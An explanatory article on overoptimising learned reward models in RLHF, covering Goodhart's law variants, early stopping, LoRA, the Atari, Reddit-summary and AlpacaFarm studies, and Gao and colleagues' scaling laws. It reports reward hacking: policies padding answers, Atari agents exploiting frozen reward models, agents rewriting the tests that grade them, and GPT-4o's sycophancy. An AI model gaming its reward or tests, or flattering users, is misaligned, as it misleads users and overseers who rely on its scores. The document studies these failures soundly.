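# Overoptimising a learned reward model, and how well early stopping and smaller updates prevent it

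## Learned reward models, and why optimising them too far does harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each pair. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible output a probability. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and developers use closely related methods for image generators.

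A reward model's score is a *proxy reward*, an estimate of the *true reward*, which is the quality people want. Early in training the two usually rise together. If training goes on long enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off and then falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. Developers can respond by building a better reward model, which usually means collecting more human judgements. They can also keep the same reward model and restrain the optimisation by stopping it early, training a smaller model, or training only part of the model. These restraints take little extra work, but whether they succeed depends on why the true reward falls.

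### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model just before the final step is the *reference policy*.

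Fitting the reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that every output y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the average of the following loss, over all the recorded comparisons, as small as possible:

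loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it, and a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. The comparisons also constrain the scores only for the kinds of output that people saw. For other kinds of output, the network's score is an extrapolation.

The simplest way to optimise against the finished reward model is *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, though it needed more computation for every answer.

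Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the policy's weights. It draws outputs from the current policy, scores them, makes those that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely, then repeats with the updated policy. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how much the policy may change in one update. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that this limit ties the policy to a recent version of itself. It slows the policy's drift from the reference policy but does not limit how far the policy can eventually drift.

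The usual measure of that drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. Natural logarithms give the result in units called nats. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree everywhere, and it grows fastest when the policy makes common what the reference policy made rare. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice developers sample outputs from the policy and average the difference between the two log-probabilities.

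Keeping only the top 1% of outputs produces a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Best-of-n sampling produces log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 nats at n = 64, and reaching 10 nats this way would take an n of about 60,000. OpenAI gives 10 nats as roughly how far reinforcement learning could go, in tasks such as summarisation, before true quality began to drop. Divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, though. As Gao and colleagues note, some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting the learned or the true reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

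Developers often build the divergence into the objective itself. Training then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and the second term is the *KL penalty*. The coefficient β sets its strength. The best possible policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β): the reference probability, tilted towards high scores. A large β leaves the tilt slight. As β shrinks, the highest-scoring outputs take over, whatever earned them their scores. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use some version of this penalty.

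### Overfitting and overoptimisation

People use the word "overfitting" for two different failures in this pipeline, and the remedies differ.

A reward model with enough weights can overfit its training comparisons, learning even the accidents of who judged what, and then predict new comparisons worse. Overoptimisation is a separate failure, in which the reward model stays fixed, the policy gets better at earning its score, and the score stops tracking what people want. Lambert distinguishes the two by what the diverging curves measure. In overfitting, both curves measure the same task on different data, whereas in overoptimisation the policy does improve at what the training rewards, but that reward never quite matched what people want.

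A developer can catch an overfitted reward model by holding back some comparisons and checking its accuracy on them. That check cannot rule out overoptimisation, because the held-back comparisons come from the same pool of outputs as the training ones, and the optimised policy produces outputs that neither set contains. The term "early stopping" can apply to either problem. It can mean ending the reward model's training when its held-out accuracy peaks, or ending the policy's training before the proxy reward peaks. Here it always has the second meaning.

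The two failures interact, since an overfitted reward model has more errors for a policy to exploit, but even a reward model that generalises well to new comparisons has some errors. Lambert mentions policies that learned to write long, confident answers that scored well without being more helpful, and policies that repeated rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) because a quirk of the reward model's training had given them high scores. Neither case has to do with memorising data; both are examples of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high proxy reward by means its designers did not intend.

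Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the score on a finite sample is the proxy and performance on everything else is the goal.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a fine warning but too loose an explanation, because it covers several mechanisms that call for different responses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and Gao and colleagues work out what each would look like in a reward model.

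*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest kind and the only unavoidable one. Any imperfect proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for errors that raise the score. The selected output is good, but its score overstates its quality.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that was accurate enough over the observed range, as when somebody fits a straight line to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relation itself may change at some boundary, as with an anemometer that reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance. Suppose that the longer answer was nearly always the better one in a reward model's training comparisons. The reward model learns to score longer answers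 higher, and the policy writes at ever greater length, well past the point where length helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says that strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional error to interpolation, because it arises within the range of the data, and extremal error to extrapolation, because it arises outside that range and is therefore harder to anticipate.

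*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality, but increasing the feature does not improve quality. For example, informative answers may tend to be both long and good. Length then predicts quality, but padding an answer adds no information. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in an experiment, with effort wasted on a feature that does no good.

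The *adversarial* variant requires another agent that has its own goals, knows about the metric and works to exploit it. In 2022 Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might no longer hold once models became capable of them. By 2026 there were real examples, and the survey by Wang and colleagues covers models that exploit the biases of an automated judge and software agents that rewrite the tests meant to grade them.

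### Why noise alone cannot make quality fall

The regressional case has an exact formula, and it rules something out. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward X plus noise Z, where X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Then, as Gao and colleagues show, the average true reward among outputs with proxy score s is

E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

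The fraction at the end is the share of any gain in score that is real. Half of the gain is real if the noise has the same variance as quality, and four fifths is real if the noise has a quarter of that variance. The fraction is the slope of the regression of X on X + Z, which is the covariance of X with X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Because X and Z are independent, this covariance equals Var(X). Variances are never negative, so the slope is never negative, and every rise in the proxy score brings some rise in true quality.

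Under these assumptions, optimisation raises true reward by less than the reward model predicts, but never lowers it. A developer who faced only this kind of error should not stop early, since each further step would still increase true reward. Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall in their experiments, so they inferred that either the noise broke the assumptions or another variant of Goodhart's law was at work. They attributed most of the fall to the extremal variant.

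Theorists have since asked which assumption has to give. One candidate is independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, kept the normal distributions but let quality and error covary by an amount c. The real share of a gain becomes

(Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c)

and this stays positive as long as quality varies more than the error does. For it to turn negative, the error must vary more than quality and must also run strongly against it, so that the worst outputs receive the largest overestimates.

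The other candidate is the shape of the error's distribution, especially how often it produces extreme values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. The weak form occurs when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent and exponentially distributed. True quality then rises to a plateau and stays there. The strong form can occur when the error follows a power law, which makes extreme values far more common. The paper's rule of thumb for such cases is that, even if proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99, it may be counter-productive to be more selective than the top 14%, which is roughly equivalent to best-of-seven.

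Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extended the question to the KL penalty. If the error is independent of quality and light-tailed (extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast), then relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and being no better than it. Such a policy produces an output with an enormous reward t on a small fraction c/t of occasions, which adds about c to the average reward however large t is. The KL divergence it adds, in nats, shrinks towards zero as t grows, because under a heavy tail the reference policy already produces such outputs often enough that they are not extremely rare.

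Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails. They scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a language model, and also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. Even the best sequence the search found was not worth exploiting, since a policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward for a KL divergence of 13 nats. They therefore attribute the falls that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between error and quality. This is a reasoned guess, because they could not search every sequence and they allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. It is plausible because a reward model's errors are rarely spread evenly over good and bad outputs, and exploits are by definition bad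 outputs that the model scores far too highly.

### A worked example: one exploit in a hundred

Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 100 answers from the reference policy is an exploit. Its true quality is 0, but the reward model ranks it above every ordinary answer. The other 99 have true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model ranks them correctly. On randomly drawn pairs, the reward model errs only when exactly one answer is an exploit, so it picks the better answer about 98% of the time and would look excellent when checked against held-out comparisons.

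Under best-of-n, the n draws contain no exploit with probability 0.99^n. In that case the winner is the best of n ordinary answers, and its average quality is n/(n + 1). Otherwise an exploit wins and the quality is 0. The expected true quality is therefore 0.99^n · n/(n + 1).

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's average percentile by proxy score | Expected true quality |
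|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 50.0 | 0.495 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 9% | 90.0 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 10% | 90.9 | 0.822 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 47% | 98.5 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 92% | 99.6 | 0.08 |

The proxy score rises with the number of draws throughout the table. True quality peaks at nine or ten draws, is back near its starting point at 64, and is close to zero at 256. Each extra draw always multiplies the chance of a clean pick by 0.99, while the benefit of another draw keeps shrinking. The second draw raises the best ordinary answer from 0.5 to 0.67 on average, but the eleventh raises it only from 0.909 to 0.917.

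In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is extremal Goodhart with a change of regime. The reward model is perfect up to the 99th percentile of the proxy score and worthless beyond it. The failure doesn't require a heavy tail, because best-of-n uses only the ranking and would behave the same if exploits scored only slightly higher than ordinary answers. A better reward model would not remove the problem either. If exploits were a hundred times rarer, at one in 10,000, true quality would peak at about 100 draws, only ten times as many as before, though it would reach 0.98 there.

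### How stopping and capacity limits are meant to work

Early stopping limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. This means using a smaller n in best-of-n, and in PPO it means making fewer updates or going back to an earlier *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model from partway through training. Stopping early doesn't change the path of optimisation, only where it ends, so it helps when most of the real gains come earlier than the harm. This is true in the example, where stopping at ten draws gives a true quality of 0.822. That is still below the 0.909 that ten draws would give without exploits, and one answer in ten is still an exploit. The proxy score doesn't show that true quality peaks at the tenth draw, so a developer has to find the peak with an outside measurement of true quality or argue for a safe distance in advance.

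A capacity limit restricts which behaviours the policy can learn. It may help if exploits are hard to express, because the constrained policy could then learn the reward model's broad, useful lessons but not its quirks. If the limit excludes good answers and exploits equally, it has no advantage over early stopping. Three quite different interventions are called capacity limits, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

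The bluntest option is to train a smaller policy, with fewer weights. This changes the starting point as well as the training, since a smaller model is usually worse before any optimisation. It is also debatable whether a smaller policy reduces overoptimisation. Lambert lists *bigger* policies among the ways to reduce it, arguing that they have more room to raise the reward while staying close to the reference policy.

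Another option keeps the model at full size and trains fewer of its weights. The most common technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed for quite different reasons: they wanted to save memory and storage. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and adds a trainable correction to it:

W + (α/k) · BA

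If W has d rows and m columns, then B is d by k and A is k by m. The rank k is small, and the constant α sets the scale. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the reference policy. For a square matrix of width 12,288, as in GPT-3, a rank of 4 means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million.

The rank of a LoRA update limits the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix can change. It doesn't limit how far the matrix can move along them, because the entries of the factors B and A can grow as large as training makes them. Hu and colleagues also found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on most of their benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt that a low-rank update is too weak to learn an exploit.

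The last form leaves training unchanged and shrinks the resulting update. Because LoRA keeps its correction BA as a separate term, a developer can multiply it by a factor λ between 0 and 1 after training. Setting λ to 1 gives the trained policy, and setting it to 0 gives the reference policy, which Hu and colleagues note can be recovered by subtracting BA. Values in between give weights on the straight line connecting the two. Halving λ halves the change in the weights but not necessarily the change in behaviour, because a network's outputs do not change in proportion to its weights. Like early stopping, this yields a model partway between the reference policy and the fully optimised one. But an earlier checkpoint lies on the path that training took, which may curve, so a model scaled back to the same distance can behave differently.

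## Overoptimisation seen against a true score: Atari games, summaries and chat models

A developer who wants to stop training early or make smaller updates needs a measure of true quality that is independent of the reward model. In Atari games, the game's own score is an exact measure. For summaries and chat answers, the closest equivalent is new human comparisons. These are expensive and noisy, and developers often use a cheaper measure instead.

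### Atari games: a frozen reward model and a falling score

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. The agents learned from recordings of an expert player and from a reward model trained on comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs a program made the comparisons by looking up which clip had earned more points, so human error could not have caused failures in those runs. A full run used 6,800 comparisons and 50 million steps of play.

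Normally the agent and the reward model trained together. After every 100,000 steps, the program compared clips of the agent's latest play and added the comparisons to the collection on which the reward model trained. To test the finished reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took the one from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from its first step, it did not do significantly better than the original method in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

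In most games the learned reward tracked the true reward well, especially when added up over 1,000 steps, so the reward models had not simply fitted their comparisons badly. But the researchers checked this on play by the agent that had trained alongside the reward model, and a new agent could reach situations that the comparisons had never covered. The match was also looser over short stretches, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. Comparisons also don't show how much better one clip is than another, so a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 in the same way that it loses to one worth 100.

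Exploits did not last when the comparisons continued throughout training. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, clips showing it lost their comparisons, and its predicted reward soon fell. Scores sometimes dipped temporarily, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. The usual RLHF pipeline freezes the reward model before policy training starts. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that training against a frozen reward model worked where that model already captured the true reward. In the Absent Supervisor environment, where it did not, the agent hacked the reward and its performance collapsed.

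Early stopping might have saved the three failed Atari runs, but only if the developer could see the game score. The Atari result doesn't carry over directly to language models because the Atari agents had no KL penalty, although part of their training rewarded copying the expert's moves.

In some runs, people made the comparisons instead of a program, which made the true score less clear. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalised the agent for dying, which the game does not do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and then making an easy hit at the restart. Even a reward model that reproduces its labels accurately can therefore lead an agent away from the game's objective.

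### Summaries: one reward model, pushed as far as 250 nats

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) studied the question in language models. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and the benchmark was the summary each poster had written. The reward model had 1.3 billion weights and had learned from about 47,000 human comparisons. The researchers used PPO to train several policies against it, varying the KL coefficient β. A coefficient of 0.10 let the policy drift 3.8 nats from its starting point, 0.07 gave 9.4 nats, and 0.05 gave 19.0. The most extreme policy reached 250. Paid readers then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

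The team shifted the reward model's scores so that the authors' summaries averaged zero. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts any summary's score into its predicted chance of being preferred to a typical author's summary.

Under light optimisation, readers did like the summaries better. As the penalty weakened further, the predicted preference kept rising while readers' actual preference fell behind it and then dropped. At the weakest penalties, a higher reward meant a summary people liked less. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written summaries, so beyond that point the reward model was scoring summaries above almost all of those written by people.

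The reward model's training data suggests why its scores failed there. Only about 2,600 of the 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a PPO-trained policy, and that policy was only 1.8 nats from its own starting point. The most heavily optimised summaries in the data came from best-of-63 sampling, at 3.2 nats. At 19 nats, the reward model was already extrapolating far beyond this data. At 250 nats, spread over a 48-token summary, the policy gave each token it wrote about 180 times the probability that the starting model did, on geometric average.

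The summaries at that distance are barely English. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, the policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", continues with "negatively effecting long term fitness progress", and ends with an obscene demand for a change of "policy" and the word "pls". Other posts received almost the same summary with different nouns. In one, a landlord with a broken fridge to repair also "stubbornly postponees", and several summaries end with "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

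The begging may come from a reward model that favours summaries asking for advice. In a separate test, the researchers took posts that told an embarrassing story without asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the posters' own summaries. A reward model with 1.3 billion weights scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, while one with 6.7 billion weights made this mistake about a quarter of the time. These were later models than the one behind the gymnastics summary, so the link is a guess. It is plausible because about two thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, and people who post about relationships usually want advice. Good summaries in the training data would then often have ended with a plea, and the policy would have learned to add one even when the post didn't ask for advice.

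The later reward models did well on more ordinary tests, which alone would have given a developer little reason to expect trouble. The smaller one picked summaries that somebody had edited to improve them over the unedited versions 79% of the time, against 84% for human judges. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it picked the original 93% of the time.

This experiment varied the strength of the penalty rather than the length of training, so it measures the harm done at different distances from the starting policy but gives only indirect evidence about when to stop a single run. A safe distance for one method also doesn't carry over to another. At equal average reward, PPO and best-of-n produced summaries of similar quality, but PPO had moved farther from the starting policy. The safe distance also depends on the reward model. The team later collected comparisons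 of the optimised policies' own summaries and trained a new reward model on the larger dataset. A policy optimised against the new model to a distance of 18 nats wrote summaries that readers preferred to the post authors' own 61% of the time.

The readers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so they were an imperfect standard, and the project took thousands of hours of their time. Later researchers often replaced them with a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human judgement, as Gao and colleagues did when they fitted curves to the rise and fall of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used one on the same Reddit posts and found overoptimisation even in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model.

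### AlpacaFarm: choosing a checkpoint, and what it costs

In practice, early stopping usually means checkpoint selection. A developer has each checkpoint answer the same test questions, asks a judge to rate the answers, and keeps the checkpoint with the best ratings. The simulator in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes this cheap by using language models as the judges.

Their starting policy was LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, after fine-tuning to follow instructions. They measured quality as a win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which a judge preferred the policy's answer to one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. The judge could be a person or a pool of 13 simulated annotators, which the team made by prompting GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003 in different ways.

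PPO ran for 390 steps, or ten passes through 20,000 instructions. The win rate peaked after only 40 to 80 steps, or about one to two passes, whether the feedback came from people or from the simulator. The best policy trained on simulated feedback came from step 40. Most of the scheduled training came after the peak and lowered the win rate, so a developer who kept the final checkpoint would have lost part of the gain.

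Finding that peak with human judges is expensive. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to evaluate a single model on the 805 instructions. Testing every tenth step of a 390-step run would take 39 evaluations and cost about $9,400, about three times the $3,000 they spent on all the human comparisons that trained the reward model. Simulated judgements cost $12 per thousand, so the same search would cost about $380. A sensible developer would test fewer checkpoints and stop once the win rate had clearly fallen.

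Noise also limits the search. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a win rate was about 1.7 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between neighbouring checkpoints may be due to chance. Picking the highest of 39 noisy results also favours checkpoints whose scores were raised by chance. This is regressional Goodhart again, with the judge's verdict as the proxy, and the winner will tend to score slightly lower on a fresh set of instructions.

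Cheap simulated judges did very well at comparing training methods but badly at judging one particular model. Dubois and colleagues tuned their methods in simulation, then retrained on human comparisons with settings from the ranges that had worked there. The simulated and human rankings of methods and baseline models had a correlation of 0.98. PPO training on simulated feedback raised the policy's simulated win rate from 37% to 47% at the checkpoint selected by that measure, but human judges gave the starting policy 44% and the selected checkpoint 43%. PPO training on real human comparisons reached 55% with human judges.

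Part of the explanation is that the team had deliberately made its simulated training labels unreliable, flipping a quarter of them at random to imitate human inconsistency. A policy trained on the more consistent labels of a single GPT-4 prompt reached a 50% win rate with human judges. But when that prompt supplied both the training labels and the evaluation, the win rate never started to fall, so a developer who relied on it would have trained far past the point where quality peaked under human feedback. The prompt agreed with people on individual comparisons about as often as the simulated pool did, and about as often as people agreed with one another, so a judge's agreement rate does not show whether it can detect the peak.

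The team attributes the missing downturn to consistent labels. Human annotators contradict one another and themselves, and training on contradictory labels makes a reward model worse. In a test with best-of-n sampling, quality fell at high n when 25% of the labels were flipped, but not when 17.5% were. This is compatible with the result that independent noise in a score cannot make true quality fall, because that result concerns noise in the score itself. Random label errors go through training first, and presumably become lasting mistakes about particular kinds of answer, which a policy can exploit.

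People picked the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. Optimisation also lengthened the answers, with best-of-16 raising their average length from 278 characters to 570. Some of the improvement before the peak may therefore reflect a preference for longer answers. AlpacaFarm was still a useful test bed for later work. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023), for example, compared low-rank training runs with AlpacaFarm's full fine-tuning.

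### GPT-4o: when the user trials agreed with the reward

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025. On Friday 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

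OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight on each signal shapes the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them.

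The update then went through the company's usual reviews:

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers found it slightly off |

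Nothing in this process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had only a vague unease to weigh against good metrics, and it went ahead with the release, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

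The A/B test shared a source of error with the reward. Its metrics included thumbs ratings, a kind of data that the update had also added to training. If users rate agreeable answers too highly, they do so in the trial as well, and a developer who used that trial to choose among checkpoints could easily have picked a more sycophantic one. Early stopping needs a signal that tracks true quality better than the reward does, and a large sample of users doesn't provide one if their ratings have the same bias as the reward. The trial also captured only first reactions. OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

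It is less certain that this was overoptimisation in the strict sense. Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning will always favour whichever objective is easiest to raise. He describes the thumbs data as reaching the policy through a reward model, but OpenAI's account does not include that detail. It also has no measurements from different stages of training. An earlier checkpoint might have been fine, or the new mix of rewards might have made the model worse from the first step. In the second case, stopping sooner would have produced a model less sycophantic than the one released, but no better than its predecessor. The version OpenAI restored had been trained with the old rewards and was not an early checkpoint of the new run. The company later promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results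 look good.

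## A synthetic experiment that measures the peak, 2022

The experiments with human judges showed that quality peaks, but they covered too few policies and reward models to predict where the peak will occur when the reward model, its training data or the policy changes. Gao and colleagues ran an experiment without human judges to measure this.

### A reward model in place of people

Their gold reward model had 6 billion weights and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. The team drew pairs of answers from a policy, scored both with the gold model, and recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, set 10,000 aside for checking, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They left out two smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

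The policy had 1.2 billion weights in most runs and 6 billion in a few. The team optimised it against the proxies by best-of-n sampling and PPO, with no KL penalty except in one set of runs. Because the gold model can easily score any number of answers, they could track "true" reward throughout each run. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation.

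Gold reward rose and then fell even though the labels contained no noise, so overoptimisation does not require inconsistent annotators. In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, quality no longer fell when the labels were consistent. Even with consistent labels, a proxy that is smaller than the gold model and trained on a limited number of comparisons makes lasting mistakes, and strong enough optimisation exploits them.

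The curves are smooth only after averaging over many questions, and results for individual questions are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million weights, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the highest proxy score went to a garbled description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The same answer still had the highest proxy score out of 1,000.

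### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that a short formula describes the curve for each method. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence:

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the size of the change, so its square root, d, behaves more like an ordinary distance. In PPO runs without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time.

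With R for the gold reward, the fitted laws are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · log d)

The researchers fitted the positive coefficients a and b separately for each method, and both depend on the reward model. The a term makes the curve rise, and the b term bends it downward.

The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b · exp(a/b − 1).

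With invented best-of-n coefficients of a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Since KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, reaching the peak takes about 147 draws. Drawing only 19 answers gives 2 nats and a gold reward of 0.73, which is nine tenths of the gain for an eighth of the computation. At 60,000 draws the reward falls to 0.53, and it would reach zero at about 24 million.

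For reinforcement learning, let a = 1 and b = 0.4, again only as an illustration. The gold reward peaks at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It reaches 1.8 there and returns to zero at about 148 nats.

The laws also show how much reward is lost by stopping before or after the peak. If x is the stopping distance divided by the peak distance, the policy keeps a share x(2 − x) of the peak reward under best-of-n and x(1 − log x) under reinforcement learning, whatever the values of a and b.

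| KL divergence when optimisation stops | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak's | 75% | 85% |
| Half the peak's | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice the peak's | 83% | 92% |
| Four times the peak's | 0% | 61% |

The top of the curve is fairly flat, so a developer who misses the peak by a factor of two loses little, and loses less by stopping too early than too late. This matters because the peak is hard to locate under reinforcement learning, where its position depends exponentially on a/b. If b in the second example were 0.32 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from 20 nats to 70. A developer who expected the peak at 20 nats and stopped there would still get 87% of the available gain. If the peak were at 20 nats and the developer trained to 70, they would get 70%.

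Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new measurements followed the predicted curve. The reinforcement learning law also extrapolated well from the early part of a run to the later part, but this was a less strict test because the researchers had already seen the later data when they chose the law's form.

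That law is also known to have an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the resulting formula extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, R = d(a − b · d^γ), also has a finite slope at the start, but it needs a third coefficient, and the best fits had such a small γ that the curve nearly matched the logarithmic one. The logarithmic law is best treated as a good description of the middle and later parts of a run.

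The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rose roughly linearly with d well past the point where the gold reward began to fall.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. With a policy of 1.2 billion weights and 90,000 comparisons as data, *b* fell smoothly as the reward model grew, approximately with the logarithm of its number of weights. Under reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every reward model, so the whole benefit came from the smaller *b*, which makes the peak later and higher. Shrinking the reward model therefore makes overoptimisation worse, and limiting capacity can only help if the limit applies to the policy.

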